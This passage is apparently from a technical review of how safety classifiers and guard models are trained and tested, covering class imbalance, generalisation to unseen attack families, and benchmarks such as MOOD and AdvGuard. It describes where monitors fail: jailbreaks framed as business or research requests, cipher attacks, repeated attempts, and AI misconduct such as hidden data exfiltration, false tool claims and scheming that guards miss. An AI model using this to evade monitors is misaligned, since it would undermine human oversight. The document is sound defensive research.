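| 50% unsafe, no generated prompts | 1,078 | 0.935 | 0.977 | 1.7% | 0.956 | 0.952 |

The first two versions each had about 1,168 unsafe prompts. To balance the data, the team discarded about 92% of the safe prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of having fewer safe examples. Training length may also have changed, because at the paper's batch size of 32, one pass takes about 508 updates on the full data and 73 on the balanced data.

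An upward shift in scores would produce part of the difference. Balancing multiplied the odds of harm in the training data by about 13, and the threshold stayed at 50%, so the balanced model should flag more harmful and harmless prompts. It did flag more of both, and raising its threshold would undo some of that increase.

The natural mix also does better on AUPRC and the precision-recall curves, which don't depend on a threshold. But the test set has only 665 prompts, 133 of them unsafe. A single safe prompt ranked above all the unsafe ones would lower an otherwise perfect AUPRC by about 0.03, more than the 0.02 gap between the two models. The curves of both balanced models do dip at the highest scores, which Chu and colleagues attribute to a few safe prompts near the top of the ranking.

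The other differences are just as small in absolute terms. The balanced model caught 128 unsafe prompts and raised 5 false alarms, while the main model caught 125 and raised 1. Even if the balanced model's five false alarms included the main model's one, a difference in false alarms this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

If the difference in false alarms is real, then at the 0.23% unsafe share that annotators confirmed in the chat log, the main model would have a precision of about 54% and the balanced model about 19%. Chu and colleagues sensibly treat false alarms as the most practical difference between the versions, and describe the overall differences as small. The choice of mix changed F1 by only 0.003, whereas fine-tuning on local data raised it from 0.676 for the original Llama Guard to 0.965.

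### Class weights in smaller classifiers

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) directly tested class weights on a TextCNN, a small network that detects informative short sequences of words. Removing the extra weight on unsafe examples lowered macro-F1 by 0.171 and F1 on the sparse self-harm category by 0.377. Recall on unsafe text fell from about 49% to 26%, while the false-positive rate fell from about 17% to 9%.

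According to the paper, the unweighted model defaults to "safe", so it flags less of everything. Raising the weighted model's threshold would have a similar effect. If the scores of safe and unsafe texts follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the weighted model flagged 9% of harmless text, as the unweighted model did, would cut its recall to about 34%, compared with the unweighted model's 26%. By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the lost recall came from a shift in scores and the rest from worse ranking. The test used one random seed, so the part due to ranking is especially uncertain.

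Tuning only one model's thresholds can make a comparison misleading. Górski and colleagues' Polish classifier first appeared to have a higher macro-F1 than a rival called Sójka, but they had tuned only their own model's thresholds, and the lead disappeared when they tuned both. They also found that class weights helped on familiar data but hurt on adversarial prompts, as did averaging the model's representations of all the tokens instead of using the one at the start of the text. The weights may therefore have hurt because the team was fitting the familiar data more closely, rather than because of anything specific to weighting.

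### Mostly safe and mostly unsafe batches

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model to check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The model first learned from 3,000 written examples, then from 4,000 more through a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several verdicts on the same example. Each verdict earns half a point for the correct safety label and another half for also naming the correct type of risk. The algorithm then reinforces verdicts that scored above that example's average.

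To correct for imbalance, the researchers multiplied each example's training signal by an inverse-frequency weight, recalculated for every batch. In a batch with 25% unsafe examples, an unsafe example gets a weight of 2 and a safe one gets 0.67. The researchers compared training with and without these weights on two mixes.

| Unsafe share of training batches | Class weights | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
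| 75% | No | 79.57% | 81.24% |
| 75% | Yes | 81.48% | 82.62% |
| 25% | No | 84.00% | 83.16% |
| 25% | Yes | 83.33% | 83.36% |

Changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples moved F1 by 1.92 points without weights and 0.74 points with them, so the weights made training less sensitive to the mix. Most of this reduction in sensitivity came from batches that were mostly unsafe. When unsafe examples were the minority, as they usually are in safety data, the weights added only 0.20 points of F1 and lowered accuracy by 0.67 points.

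The model's earlier training may explain this. Before reinforcement learning, it correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. It needed to flag fewer cases, and batches with more safe examples moved it in that direction. Giving more weight to the unsafe minority weakened that effect.

Class counts also matter less in GRPO than in ordinary training. If every verdict on an example earns the same reward, none is above average, so the example contributes nothing to training. Zheng and colleagues found that guard models changed their verdicts more often on whichever class they judged less accurately. The weaker class may therefore already supply more of the training signal, whatever its share of the batch.

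The study's final method, Balance-GRPO, adds a second weight that grows for whichever class currently has the lower accuracy. The paper compares it with two simpler ways of helping the safe class: raising the share of safe examples to 70%, and giving safe examples a fixed weight of 1.5 and unsafe examples a fixed weight of 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy on safe cases | Accuracy on unsafe cases | Average of the two |
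|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.3% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |

The simpler corrections mostly reduced one kind of error by increasing the other, as changing the threshold would. Balance-GRPO had the highest average, but it beat ordinary GRPO by just 0.6 points. Its benefit was clearer when the guard checked an agent carrying out tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, the agent completed 90.7% of its harmless tasks with Balance-GRPO and 85.3% with ordinary GRPO, while the share of successful attacks was only slightly higher with Balance-GRPO (1.2% versus 0.9%).

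Of 100 agent records that people had checked by hand, Balance-GRPO classified 82 correctly, compared with 75 for ordinary GRPO. It got four more safe records and three more unsafe ones right, so it improved on both classes in this small test.

Zheng and colleagues repeated their main evaluations three times without retraining the model, so the repeats don't measure how much the results would change with a different random seed for training. That variation alone could plausibly explain differences of one or two points in F1. The mixes were also far more balanced than most safety data, since even the scarcer class made up a quarter of each batch.

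### When there are no labels to weight

Class weights and balanced sampling both need labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that have no labels for the task in question. These unsupervised elicitation methods try to draw out what a language model already knows by looking for consistent patterns in its answers or internal activations.

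In one test, each example was a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent that was either doing its assigned task or trying to download and run malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. About 2,750 sequences were available for training, with twice as many safe ones as malicious ones, so the 99% set could have contained at most about 19 malicious sequences.

None of the unsupervised methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when the training set was 99% or 100% safe. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Its training data included no command sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With balanced data, an unsupervised method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) reached 0.75 even on the smaller model.

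With CCS, imbalance can damage the ranking itself. The method takes a question about whether the commands are suspicious, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the language model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" copy's activations, and likewise for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the appended word and leave the difference between true and false answers.

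Suppose a true answer adds 1 along some direction in the activations and a false answer subtracts 1. In a balanced set, the average is zero, so subtracting it leaves every example's signal unchanged. If 99% of the sequences are safe, "Yes" is almost always false and its average is −0.98. Subtracting that average leaves a signal of −0.02 for a safe sequence and 1.98 for a malicious one. Nearly all the training examples then carry almost no information about truth, and if every sequence is safe, none of the examples carry any.

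This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods on solutions to school mathematics problems. CCS did worse when trained on only correct solutions than on balanced data, as expected. But it did at least as well when trained on only incorrect solutions as on balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

The results are evidence that imbalance can be harmful, but they don't show whether loss weights help, because these methods have no labels to weight. The paper suggests using the language model's own first guesses as rough labels for resampling the data, but doesn't test this. The rarer malicious sequences are, the higher the share of false alarms would be in a sample chosen this way.

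### Why the advice conflicts

The four main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Mishra and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Canavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Five classifiers, up to 8 billion parameters | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion |
| Unsafe share in training | 3.7%, or 20% after resampling | 7.2% or 50% | 25% or 75% | 50%, 1% or 0% |
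| Unsafe training examples | About 1,090 | About 1,168 in the main comparison | 3,500 in the full training set | At most about 19 in the 1% set |
| Main measures | AUPRC, recall and F1 | Precision, false-positive rate and AUPRC | Accuracy and F1 | AUROC |
| Threshold | Highest F1 on validation data | The more likely verdict | The verdict the model writes | None needed |

Mishra and colleagues and Chu and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with about 1,100 unsafe examples. Mishra's team chose a weighted loss, while Chu's team preferred to keep the original mix of safe and unsafe examples. Both findings can be right, because Chu's team never tried a weighted loss, and the balanced version it did try relied on undersampling, which Mishra's team didn't choose for any classifier.

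The choice of metric alone could produce a disagreement. Under the Mishra team's selection rule, the balanced model with generated prompts wins on the TWGuard results. The main model's recall is 0.023 lower, just outside the tie margin, so its higher F1 and AUPRC don't count. In the *StepGuard* comparison, the winner under the same rule would be the model from before reinforcement learning, which has the lowest average accuracy of the five. A team that cares most about false alarms would make the opposite choice in both cases.

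The models also differ before training starts. A TextCNN trained from scratch has to learn from the data how often to answer "unsafe", while a guard model already has a tendency that may be too strict or too lenient for the new task. StepGuard flagged too many safe actions before reinforcement learning, while the original Llama Guard missed 44% of the unsafe Taiwanese prompts. Giving unsafe examples more weight would push StepGuard to flag even more safe actions but would push Llama Guard to catch more unsafe prompts, even if both had the same share of unsafe training data.

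The best remedy for a small encoder may also not be the best for a large generative model. *VulDec* (2026), a study of detecting security flaws in compiled software, compared corrections for class imbalance across several kinds of model, using validation data in which 3% of the cases were vulnerable. For two large language models built for code, undersampling to equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples worked best. However, the resulting F1 scores were only about 0.22, and detecting software flaws is a different problem from detecting harmful conversations.

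### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A small experiment on the corpus Mishra and colleagues released could separate the effect of balancing the classes from the effect of discarding safe data. Their training set has about 26 safe pairs for every harmful one. A researcher could keep all 1,090 harmful pairs in every run and vary only the number of safe pairs and the weights.

| Safe pairs kept | Training loss reflects 3.7% harmful | Training loss reflects 50% harmful |
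|---|---|---|
| All 28,600 | No weights | Harmful pairs get 26 times the weight |
| 1,090 | Safe pairs get 26 times the weight | No weights |

Comparing the rows would measure how much discarding safe data hurts performance, and comparing the columns would measure the effect of balance. Chu and colleagues compared the equivalents of the top-left and bottom-right cells, so both factors changed at once. Every run should have the same number of updates, and each cell needs about five runs with different random seeds. Repeating the design with a small encoder, a guard model and a general language model without guard training would test whether the starting model matters. That makes 60 training runs, which is manageable with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Chu and colleagues trained their models on a single graphics card.

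The researcher should then compare the models twice, first with the threshold at 50% and again with each model's threshold set to flag 1% of a separate sample of safe conversations. Only a difference that remains at equal false-positive rates would mean the weights improved the ranking.

The test set would have to be larger than those in the existing studies. If two models disagree on 8% of unsafe cases, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in recall would require about 700 unsafe cases. The test set in Mishra and colleagues' corpus has about 249, enough to detect a difference of about five points. The results for the Polish classifier suggest that the researcher would also need a second test set from sources not used in training.

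## Do detectors trained on known attacks catch new ones?

Researchers usually test a safety classifier on a random split of their labelled conversations, training on perhaps 80% and testing on the rest. With the six attack families from the earlier example, about 48 of the 60 unsafe test conversations would come from the largest family, which would also have about 190 conversations in the training data. Even a family of ten would have about eight in the training data. A high score therefore mainly shows that the classifier recognises new examples from attack families it was trained on.

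A held-out-family test removes one attack family from training, uses it only for testing, and repeats this for each family. Small families give only rough estimates. A held-out-dataset test does the same with whole datasets, which is easier because few datasets record each example's family. However, datasets differ in more than their attacks, so the score may drop because the attacks are new, because the text is formatted differently, or because the dataset's creators defined "unsafe" differently.

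### Cross-validation against held-out datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The datasets cover direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text such as company emails. The classifiers are mostly linear probes on a language model's activations. In cross-validation, which repeats the random split until every prompt has been in a test set, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. In the held-out test, Fomin trained on 17 datasets, scored the prompts in the remaining one, repeated this for each dataset, and pooled the scores. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means that the chance of a random safe prompt outscoring a random unsafe one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

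| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Pooling may exaggerate the gap a little, because the held-out scores come from 17 different classifiers (Fomin merged two similar datasets), and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best threshold varied widely between rounds. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, where no pooling is involved. Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison with a classifier trained on the same source.

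| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts, half and half | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
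| SafeGuard | Manipulated and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Every email in the Enron dataset is harmless, so any email a classifier flags there is a false positive. The false-positive rate was 0.8% for a classifier trained on Enron emails and 17.4% for one trained without them. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data probably contained prompt injections, so the classifier may have learned to treat an email as a sign of attack. Classifiers can therefore do as badly on new kinds of safe text as on new attacks.

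The averages also hide large differences in recall between similar datasets, and between models on the same dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in a tool's response, recall was 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with Qwen 3.5 2B. A developer couldn't have predicted either figure from the cross-validation score, which was above 0.99 for both models.

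Malicious prompts make up 47% of Fomin's data, so the experiment measures the effect of a change in source, not rarity. A detector in live traffic would face both. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 71.2% of the jailbreaks in held-out datasets and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, only about 1% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

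### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless ones. In these eleven, a prompt's source determines its label, so a classifier can score well in cross-validation by learning the layout of each source.

The activations that the safety probe uses usually contain enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier on them to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many mostly inactive features that are easier to interpret.

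To see whether the safety classifier relies on such information, Fomin compared its coefficients with and without each dataset. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose coefficient drops from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is removed from the training data has a retention of 0.05, so nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 had a retention below 0.5 and so counted as shortcuts. That cut-off is arbitrary. Seven features would count as shortcuts with a cut-off of 0.3, and 28 would with a cut-off of 0.7.

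These shortcuts don't explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed all 14, the pooled AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Across five datasets that mix safe and malicious prompts, accuracy was also 12.5 points lower in the held-out test than in cross-validation, so the problem isn't limited to datasets with a single label.

The problem may be hard to remove because the directions in the activations that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that separate harmful prompts from safe ones. Deleting them therefore also removes useful information. In another experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions that best identify the dataset and deleted them before training the safety probe. Held-out performance should have improved if those directions carried only the source of the prompt, but it fell by 1.75 points on average. Deleting 16 random directions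 changed almost nothing. The effect varied across datasets, with recall rising by 21.4 points on one dataset of injections in emails and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

### Seven fixes

Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap, including several from earlier sections. The first six in the table used Llama 3.1 8B and the last used Gemma 3 27B.

| Fix | Change in held-out result, in points |
|---|---|
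| Train a second network to identify the dataset, and penalise the classifier when it succeeds | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of their dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance safe and malicious examples, within each dataset or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
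| Set 22 dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 |

The changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUROC, so one can't say what fraction of the gap each fix closed. Still, a change of less than one point is small when accuracy on some datasets fell by 20 points or more. Even the best result may overstate how well the method works, since Fomin seems to have used the test datasets to help choose the 22 features.

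Class balancing could change little here because the data were nearly balanced and the original probe already used balanced class weights, so the result isn't evidence against class weights where unsafe examples are rare. Weighting by dataset or attack category tests the idea behind sampling by family more fairly, and it made held-out performance slightly worse. But Fomin didn't search every setting, and the seven didn't include Group DRO, which adjusts the weights by loss.

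A stricter version of the test removed all the datasets in an attack category from training at once. Accuracy on harmful requests then fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are so similar that training on one had helped with the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and on injections hidden in documents fell by only about one point each. Holding out a single dataset can therefore be too easy a test when a similar dataset stays in training.

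### A benchmark with controlled training data

Guard models that companies have released are harder to test, because outsiders rarely know everything in their training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes a training set of 85,164 conversations that deliberately leaves out seven kinds of failure. A language model, told how harmful to be, wrote the responses to ordinary chat prompts, and a second model labeled the results.

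One of the seven test sets contains jailbreaks, such as harmful requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The other six contain misconduct by the AI system: pretending that a failed or nonexistent tool worked, secretly sending a user's data to someone else, writing insecure code, reasoning about how to hide a harmful plan, flattering the user absurdly, and giving advice meant to control the user.

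Feng and colleagues used another language model to check whether the training data overlapped with the test sets. Given a description of each test set, the model matched 2.9% of training conversations to jailbreaks and 7.8% to controlling advice. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. Any real matches would have made those test sets slightly easier than they should have been.

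Every detector used a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall of a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with one or two out-of-distribution detectors, which score how unlike the training data a conversation is. The last row averages only the seven unseen failures. (The paper's own averages, 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors, also include the familiar unsafe cases.)

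| Unsafe test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
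| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard caught roughly half as many unseen jailbreaks as familiar unsafe cases, and almost none of the tool deception or insecure code. A guard with 27 billion parameters instead of 9 billion did only slightly better, with recall on jailbreaks rising from 46.3% to 49.5%.

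### Measuring unfamiliarity

The out-of-distribution detectors need no unsafe examples, and Feng and colleagues fitted both to the safe training conversations alone. They may therefore help catch the cipher attacks discussed earlier, which are missing from the training data, because a message in cipher can register as unusual even if the detector was never trained on a cipher attack.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's activations $h$ lie from those of the safe training data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

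$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the safe activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance. If one feature typically varies by 10 units and another, unrelated one by 1, a conversation 5 units from the mean has a distance of 0.5 along the first feature and 5 along the second. Only the second is unusual.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict safe conversations word by word, then measured its average surprise on new ones. For a conversation of $T$ tokens,

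$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it is a weak measure when only a few words matter. Suppose a 200-token conversation normally has a perplexity of 4. If half the tokens are gushing praise, each with a probability of 5%, perplexity rises to 8.9. If instead ten tokens name a tool that doesn't exist, each with a probability of 0.1%, it rises to just 5.3. This fits the results, where perplexity helped detect flattery but not deception about tools.

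To combine the scores, the team adds the unfamiliarity score to the guard's score with a weight $\lambda$:

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

The team chose the weight $\lambda$ without using the unseen failures, taking the largest value that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. However, they also compared six ways of extracting the activations and picked the one that did best on those same unseen failures. Recall on unseen jailbreaks was 64.7% with that method and between 50.0% and 54.9% with the other five. The smaller gain from the other five may be closer to what a developer would get on attacks that nobody has collected yet.

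The benefit also varies with the model and the threshold. Using both detectors raised recall on jailbreaks from 32.0% to 58.0% for the largest Qwen guard, but only from 49.5% to 51.6% for the largest Gemma guard. With false positives limited to 0.5% instead of 1%, using both raised the 9B guard's average recall, which includes familiar cases, only from 33.7% to 35.5%. This is a serious limitation because deployed classifiers may need false-positive rates well below 0.5%.

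In a simpler approach, Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and took the highest of their scores, hoping that the models would disagree on unfamiliar conversations. But the models mostly made the same mistakes, and average recall on the unseen failures was slightly lower than with a single guard.

### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

Unusual conversations are often harmless, so flagging them can cause false alarms. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both.

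The team then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal for the Mahalanobis detector. Its false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and its average recall on the unsafe test sets stayed at 44.8%. This large improvement took very little labelling, but 7.6% is still more than seven times the rate on familiar conversations. A company would also have to find each kind of unusual but harmless traffic before it could add examples. If 1% of safe traffic were flagged as often as the Swahili conversations were at first, the overall false-positive rate would double from about 1% to 2%.

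All the Swahili conversations were safe, so the results don't show how well these detectors would catch unsafe ones. The guard's perfect result might mean that it can recognise harmless Swahili text, or that it gives a low score to anything in Swahili. Adding safe examples could also make harmful Swahili conversations look more normal to the out-of-distribution detector. A fair test of the 20-example fix would include harmful Swahili conversations.

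### More varied training data

Commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than the MOOD training set contains, and broad enough training might help them recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of their test sets into the training data.

The researchers first trained seven guards, each with one extra kind of failure in its training data. For each kind's test set, they counted the conversations that at least one of the six guards trained on the other kinds would catch. They then trained a single guard on all six other kinds together. Both approaches use the same extra data, so the comparison is meant to isolate any benefit from learning the six kinds together. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B.

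| Unseen failure | Original guard | Any of six guards with one extra kind each | One guard with six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

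Training on the six kinds together clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but elsewhere it made little difference or slightly hurt performance. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

The comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six separate guards can flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they may have a false-positive rate of up to 6%, while the single guard is limited to 1%. The single guard, trained on six extra kinds of unsafe example, did better than the original guard on every test set. Its average recall was 51.8%, against 31.3% for the original and 39.2% for the original with both out-of-distribution detectors. Some of this gain comes from test sets similar to the extra training data, such as the two about tools. Without those two, the averages are 58.3%, 43.2% and 54.3%, so the single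 guard still does slightly better than the original with detectors, mostly because of scheming. For jailbreaks, the detectors helped more.

The extra training data could also have taught the guard a shortcut, such as flagging any use of tools. The added conversations were all unsafe, while the familiar safe conversations used to set the threshold began with ordinary chat prompts. A guard using this shortcut might therefore score better on the unseen tool deception without raising false alarms in the test. Testing it on safe conversations that also use tools, like the matched ones described earlier for role-play, would show whether it had learned to recognise deception.

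### Ten guard models on unseen prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on prompts from public datasets and on new prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

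The 33.8% accuracy represents 49 correct answers on 145 new prompts, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 42%. Chance in the choice of prompts can't explain a 57-point drop, but it could easily explain the 6.5-point drop of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young describes as the best at generalising. That model also had less room to fall, since its accuracy on public prompts was just 56.2%.

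Accuracy on the two sets of prompts isn't directly comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A guard that flagged nothing would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one, though it would be no worse at detecting attacks. Over both sets combined, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and allowed 97.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be about 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one. Its measured accuracy was 51.1% and 24.8%, so nearly all of the 26-point drop comes from the difference in the share of harmless prompts.

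Qwen3Guard's drop is different. By the published counts, its recall on harmful prompts was about 90% for public sources and between 29% and 36% for the new ones. (The counts have some loose ends: the sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but Young gives a total of 1,445.)

One explanation is that Qwen3Guard's training data included the public prompts or close copies of them, which would make the public test resemble a random split. Young considers this possible but can't prove it. Another explanation is that the new prompts use a different style. Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and many present a request as academic research or a company security check. Across all the models, guards allowed 87.3% of the prompts with a business framing, but at most 24.4% of the harmful prompts in any JailbreakBench category.

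Fomin's results also suggest that guards can detect harmful topics without detecting attack techniques. In that study, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks.

### When the policy is new

Some of Young's unseen prompts would also count as harmless under many policies. One, given as an example of a borderline case, asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Another asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. A third tells a shop's assistant to ignore the returns policy and explain how to get a refund on an old purchase. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but this shows only that they applied the same rules. A guard model trained to detect weapons, violence and fraud wasn't trained to flag refund requests, and a shop that wants them flagged has introduced a new policy.

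MOOD raises the same issue. Its training labels define harm mostly by the content of ordinary chat responses, while its tests include insecure code and secret tool use. A guard that misses these may be correctly applying the definition of harm it was trained on.

One remedy is to have a language model apply a written policy. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow general instructions, without safety labels, and gave them a written set of principles. The version based on Gemma 2 9B caught 50.1% of familiar unsafe conversations and an average of 13.6% of the unseen kinds, less than half the ordinary guard's average on the unseen kinds. It did better than the guard on hidden tool use, catching 14.7% against 2.8%. The five models of other sizes caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate, probably because they gave the worst possible score to more than 1% of safe conversations, so no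 threshold could meet the limit.

The wording of the instruction matters a lot. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge prompts that might contain injections hidden in documents or emails. With a general instruction, the model caught 11.0% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. Naming this type of attack in the instruction raised recall to 23.5% and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.5%. Adding three examples raised recall to 46.0% and the false-positive rate to 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst gave 93.0% recall, but with a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

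The second and third results are encouraging because a developer can name a new attack within minutes, without training a model, though someone still has to know that the attack exists. These judges were small models from 2024, and more capable ones may follow a written policy much better.

### A detector that did generalise

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report almost perfect results on unseen attack families. Their system, AdvGuard, detects attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a language model. They trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth. Each test used about 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks, and it flagged none of the harmless cases.

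AdvGuard differs from the detectors in the other studies mainly in that it classifies groups of linked queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session, if the two are similar enough. Once a group has at least 30 queries and an unusually high total similarity, a neural network examines it, using the strength of each link and the pattern of connections but not the queries' words.

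One of the four attack families rephrases requests, another optimises them with a separate model, the third uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and the last mutates existing prompts. All four produce many similar queries with the same purpose, so a network that learned this pattern from three families could recognise it in the fourth, however different the wording. The families in MOOD and in Fomin's datasets share no such feature.

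AdvGuard also has far more evidence for each decision than a classifier that reads one prompt. When Nayan and colleagues used only its first stage, which reads individual queries, recall was 69% on attacks mixed into ordinary conversations. Adding the later stages raised recall to 100%.

The test was easier for harmless prompts than for attacks. The team excluded whole attack families from training but split the harmless prompts at random, so the classifier had already seen text from the same sources as the harmless test prompts. Fomin's Enron result shows how much that can matter. Also, even with no false positives in about 1,000 harmless cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

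The 99.98% figure also comes from testing the network alone on prepared groups of queries, half of them attacks. When Nayan and colleagues ran the whole system on mixed traffic with one attack query for every nine harmless ones, recall ranged from 91.1% to 100% and the false-positive rate reached 3.4%. These results are still good, and they suggest that developers should look for features that many attacks share, such as persistent rephrasing, where they exist. A jailbreak that works on the first attempt would involve no rephrasing to detect.

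### Attackers who respond to the detector

Holding out an attack family or dataset tests a detector on a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand, whereas a real attacker can see that a request was blocked and try something else. Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from the failures. If a detector catches 70% of new jailbreaks and its misses are independent, someone who tries ten different ones has a 97% chance of getting at least one through.

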